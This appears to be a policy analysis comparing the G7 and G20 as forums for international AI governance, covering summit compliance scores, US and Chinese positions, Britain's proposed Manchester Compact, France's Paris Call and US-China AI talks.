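The Toronto researchers choose a few commitments from each summit and give every member one of three scores. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to act or doing the opposite. They average the scores and convert the average, S, to a percentage with the formula P = 50 × (S + 1). A group in which every member had started but none had finished would get 50 percent. If half the members had finished and the rest had started, the group would get 75 percent, about the same as the G7's overall figure.

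That 74 percent also covers more than AI. Scott's *G7 France* shows that it is based on 22 assessed commitments on digital subjects generally. G7 summits have made 332 such commitments.

Kirton's earlier paper gives an average of 92 percent for AI alone, but this is based on only four promises. Leaders scored 100 percent on a 2019 promise to continue exploring ways to advance their work on AI, and 100 percent for telling ministers in 2023 to set up the Hiroshima AI Process. They scored 94 percent on a 2021 promise to try to rally partners around a human-centred approach. Their lowest score was 75 percent, on a 2018 pledge to promote retraining for workers, which was the only one of the four that called for new programmes at home.

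The interim scores for Kananaskis appear to follow the same pattern. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026) report in *G7 France* that by December 2025, members had scored 100 percent on investment in quantum technology but only 63 percent on the security of data and communications.

The G20's compliance score is almost identical to the G7's. Kirton (2026), in *G20@20 Review's Recommendations and G20 Compliance*, reports 75 percent compliance with digital commitments, based on 19 assessments, and 71 percent across all subjects. The most recent digital commitment in that average dates from 2021, so it excludes the New Delhi summit and everything after it. For the Rio summit, the researchers assessed one digital commitment, to work with online platforms on transparency, and members scored 79 percent.

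Governments could do well on the Rio promise fairly easily, even if platforms became no more transparent. Wu and Kaur gave full marks to governments that took an active part in meetings with platforms and with other interested groups. A government that attended both kinds of meeting but left no evidence of what it said could still get partial credit. Thirteen of the 21 members received +1, seven received 0 and Mexico received −1.

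The choice of promises probably raises the scores too. The researchers look for commitments that they can measure and that members can at least partly meet within a year. This is reasonable for an annual report, but it favours modest promises. The scores also can't separate what governments did because of a summit from what they would have done anyway. They cover only governments, so a high G7 score is no evidence that AI companies follow the Hiroshima code.

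The scores are more useful for comparing one member's behaviour across the two forums. The United States scored 84 percent on the Kananaskis digital commitments, but 27 percent on the 13 commitments assessed from Rio, the lowest of any G20 member. The subjects differ, since the Rio set included climate change and humanitarian aid for Gaza. But the administration also changed. The Biden administration agreed to the Rio text two months before it left office, and the Trump administration was in power for most of the assessment period. President Trump agreed to the Kananaskis commitments himself.

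## Effectiveness: which forum can bring the main AI powers to agree

The practical case for the G20 is that it includes both the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, so it could reach a deal to limit advanced AI. Such a limit will not hold unless both accept it, because a country that slows down alone lets the other get ahead. The G7 could not reach such a deal because China is not a member.

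The G20 does include both the United States and China, but whether coordination needs both depends on what governments want to coordinate. A pact to pause dangerous AI work would need both, but Britain and Canada can compare ways of testing models without China. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that attendance leads to agreement. Two governments can attend the same summit and agree on very little, and the United States did not attend the G20 summit in 2025.

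### The United States: absent, then in the chair

Under President Biden, the United States did its most detailed AI diplomacy in the G7, where it helped create the Hiroshima principles. The Trump administration has been much more hostile to international AI rules. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and the United States declined to sign the summit's statement, Stan reported.

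The United States also disliked South Africa's agenda for the G20. Secretary of State Marco Rubio refused to attend a G20 meeting in Johannesburg that February, complaining that the hosts were promoting "solidarity, equality, & sustainability", according to Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Snubs G-20 Meeting Citing South Africa’s Focus on Equality* (2025). When the United States boycotted the leaders' summit in November, the other members adopted a declaration without it.

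The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* presents this as a danger for Washington, because norms are hard to change once governments settle on them and a country that stays away may end up following rules that others wrote. That could happen eventually, but there is little sign of it yet. The Johannesburg text put no real pressure on American companies, and nine months later the United States hosted the Chapel Hill meeting, where ministers agreed on a text much closer to its views. The United States has the most advanced AI companies and seems able to miss a year without losing much.

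The United States has had even more influence as host. Rubio planned an agenda of deregulation, energy security and technological innovation, according to National Herald's *Rubio outlines US plans for G20 in 2026*. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, Patrick (2026) quoted two unnamed delegates who said American negotiators had pressed to remove poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the leaders' draft.

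Stan explains why Washington's September request for no new AI oversight bodies was effective. If no body exists to write rules, a government doesn't have to argue against the content of rules it dislikes. Canada had signalled that it would push for a balance between innovation and public safety, but the ministers still agreed on the sovereignty clause.

Three weeks later, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI, as Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'*. That objection would also apply to a G7 scheme if it claimed worldwide authority, so moving the work from one group to the other does not remove it.

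### South Africa's missing seat

The United States barred South Africa from its whole G20 presidency, not only the Miami summit. Rubio confirmed this in December 2025, and the Miami guest list still left South Africa out at the end of October 2026, according to The Rio Times' *US Drops South Africa From G20 Invites* (2026). South Africa's ambassador said the country would still attend the B20, the G20's business forum, in Washington in November, Daily Maverick reported, but the B20 does not negotiate the leaders' text.

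Other members objected. ANI's *South Africa Envoy Criticizes US Over G20 Exclusion* (2026) quotes Anil Sooklal, a South African high commissioner, as saying that no one country has the right to change the group's makeup. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, publicly asked Washington to invite South Africa. Neither appeal had worked by early December. A host controls its own border, and Fortune (2025) suggested that the State Department could refuse visas to officials from a country it did not want to attend.

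In practice, G20 consensus means agreement among the members at the meeting, since an absent member cannot block a text. In 2025 the G20 went ahead without the United States. In 2026 the American commerce secretary called the Chapel Hill agreement "a historic moment of unity" while his government was excluding a founding member. It is useful that the G20 can keep working through a serious quarrel, but a host can also exclude a likely objector before the talks begin.

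South Africa's absence probably made little difference for frontier AI, since the leading developers are elsewhere. Excluding China would remove the main reason for using the G20, but that seems unlikely in the near future because Trump wants Xi Jinping to attend the Miami summit. A host is most likely to exclude members it can offend without serious consequences, including the developing countries whose presence is supposed to make the G20 more legitimate than the G7.

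### China's order of preference

China objects to AI rules made by groups it does not belong to. Xi Jinping has criticised the idea of AI as a "game of rich nations", according to the Atlantic Council. But his government's first choice to replace the G7 is the UN.

At the Chapel Hill meeting, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, supported the UN as the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a fair, broadly agreed system of governance, Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026) reported. He also praised open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt, as a way to narrow the digital divide. During the two days he met separately with the heads of the American, Brazilian, Italian and Russian delegations. China evidently finds the G20 worth attending, even when the United States hosts it.

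China's preference for the UN still likely limits what it wants from the G20. If it thinks standards belong at the UN, it has little reason to help the G20 write demanding ones. The United States does not want any international body to write them. Both governments can therefore accept a weak G20 text, though for different reasons, and Chapel Hill looks like such a text.

China's complaint about clubs is also partly self-interested. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Founding and hosting the organisation would give China influence that it does not have at the UN. Beijing can reply that it invited other countries to take part, whereas countries cannot apply to join the G7.

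### What the G7 gains from being small

The G7's supporters expect allies to share information they would never show China, and to act while a larger group is still negotiating. The Evian summit in June 2026 was a hard test of these expectations.

The week before, the American government had barred all non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic had to suspend access for all its customers, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). The order applied equally to users from China and from G7 allies such as Britain and Canada.

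Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI" and that countries needed to "build out and diversify". His government had already announced a plan to help middle powers develop alternatives to the largest AI companies. At Evian, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. G7 membership had evidently not already made the allies trusted partners, at least for access to frontier models. It did give them a meeting with Trump within about a week of the order, though this was partly luck because the summit was already scheduled.

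The G7 did better at attracting AI developers. ABC News listed the three leading companies among those due at Evian, along with at least one smaller developer from each member other than the United States. The United States also brought industry leaders to Chapel Hill, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. But the Evian group was more useful for discussing safety because it included developers from all seven countries.

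Some of the most sensitive cooperation may not go through the G7. In September Burnham announced a British AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, though he gave few details. If cooperation depends on trust, two close allies may not want the other five G7 members involved.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes that Britain can get Washington and Beijing to agree on more than they did at Chapel Hill. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails for the Manchester Compact:

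- **Control:** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- **Transparency:** Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- **Independent checks:** Outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
- **Public benefit:** Developers build AI for uses such as science and medicine, and keep it away from bad actors.

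This is a proposal that no other government has to accept. When Burnham presented the guardrails to MPs at a hearing, he called them "the start of a conversation" and said that Britain had no monopoly on wisdom (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is due to publish more detailed standards before the Miami summit. The target for agreement is the Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

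The American objection may be easier to overcome than it looks. The four guardrails don't require a new G20 body, since national institutes could do the checking. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Trump has called warnings about existential risk a "HOAX" but has also acknowledged some of the dangers. Burnham credited the word "guardrails" to Trump.

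China could have more trouble with the last guardrail, a promise to keep powerful models from bad actors. Once a company releases an open model, it cannot control who downloads it, so the promise could restrict the open-source AI that Jiang praised. Independent checks are awkward for both China and the United States. Burnham told MPs that experts might work inside the laboratories, but did not say who would appoint them, and it is hard to imagine either country admitting inspectors chosen by the other. According to Sputnik's *媒体：2027年G20峰会主题将是制定人工智能全球标准* (2026), a Russian state agency's summary of an article in The Economist, Burnham has conceded that it will not be easy to find a regime acceptable to both.

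Burnham's own government is not united either. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that ministers were struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law and has set no timetable for the law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This leaves him free to bargain, but he will be asking other countries for safeguards that Britain does not yet require.

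Time is probably the bigger problem. The AI Security Institute warned Burnham in November that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it stressed its uncertainty. The summit is almost a year away, and Burnham accepts that governments may need to start on safeguards before then.

Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, compares Burnham's plan with Gordon Brown's work as G20 chair after the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is flattering, because Brown was dealing with losses that every government could already see, while Burnham has to win agreement before a comparable disaster, and from an American president who does not want new bodies. The article's headline calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". Such a coalition would avoid the veto, but if either the United States or China stayed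 out, Britain would lose the advantage it sought by going to the G20.

### The Paris Call

France has already tried to build a coalition. On 9 November 2026, President Macron's government published the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which both governments and companies could sign. The version in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Of these, only Canada, France, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to the G7, and they are also the only individual members of the G20. The United States, China, India and Brazil are not on the list.

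The list of companies is stronger and includes Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds Japan's Sakana AI and four civil society organisations. Of the nine AI companies that ABC News named in its report on Evian, only Google DeepMind is on neither list. France seems to have turned the contacts from its G7 summit into written promises within five months.

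Signatories promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers committed to having ways to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. These commitments are more specific than the Manchester guardrails, and covering internal use matters because a model can be dangerous before a company releases it.

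However, the signatories made only qualified commitments. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call lacked teeth. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

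France got signatures from leading American developers without the American government's agreement. That is an advantage over the G7 and the G20, where Washington can block a text. But those companies still have to obey American law, and Washington can quickly override their arrangements with foreign customers, as the June order showed.

More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, had joined a Norwegian and Finnish initiative for international control of AI by late September, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. Governments that want faster progress are finding partners without much regard for which group those partners belong to.

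### Washington and Beijing without the others

The United States and China are also talking directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Washington announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

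These talks have produced few written commitments. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released afterwards. Still, two governments can exchange warnings about an incident without waiting for 19 other members. They can also discuss military AI, which larger forums tend to avoid.

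The talks weaken the claim that the two powers have to meet at the G20, but they might also help the G20 reach agreement. China's language about human control is close to Burnham's first guardrail, and a position that Washington and Beijing had already settled would be much easier for the G20 to adopt. The other members would then have the same complaint that countries outside the G7 have about the Hiroshima code, that it was drafted without them.

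One delegate quoted by Patrick complained that the Americans treated the Miami summit as "a pretty backdrop for a photo of Trump and Xi". But a meeting between the two presidents could easily matter more for AI than the declaration.

### Proposals for dividing the work

Few proposals would have one forum do everything. The Atlantic Council's article urged the United States to use its G20 presidency to combine the Hiroshima and OECD principles with the Johannesburg declaration. The G7 and the OECD would supply the safeguards, and the G20 would add the concern with development that the other two lacked. The committee that Ahmed and colleagues proposed in 2023 would have given the G20 a larger role in the drafting.

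The table shows who would do each of the four tasks of coordination under the more recent proposals.

| Proposal | Setting the agenda | Writing norms | Monitoring | Coordinating in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council | G20 host | G20, building on G7 and OECD principles | Not assigned | Not assigned |
| China at Chapel Hill | Not assigned | UN as main channel for standards | Not assigned | Not assigned |
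| Manchester Compact | British G20 presidency | AI Security Institute drafts, G20 members agree | Independent experts | Developers report incidents, but no one is named to coordinate |
| Paris Call | Not assigned | Governments, researchers and developers together | National authorities and outside evaluators | Alert systems linking governments and companies |

The main disagreement is over who should write the norms. The Atlantic Council and Burnham want the G20 to agree on them, China prefers the UN, and France has started with whoever is willing to sign. The British and French plans both sensibly leave monitoring to experts and national institutions.

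Crisis coordination gets the least attention. The Paris signatories want rapid alerts, but their system would not include the American and Chinese governments, the two most likely to know about a serious incident first. The channel between Washington and Beijing leaves out everyone else, and no one has yet proposed a way to connect it to the alert system.
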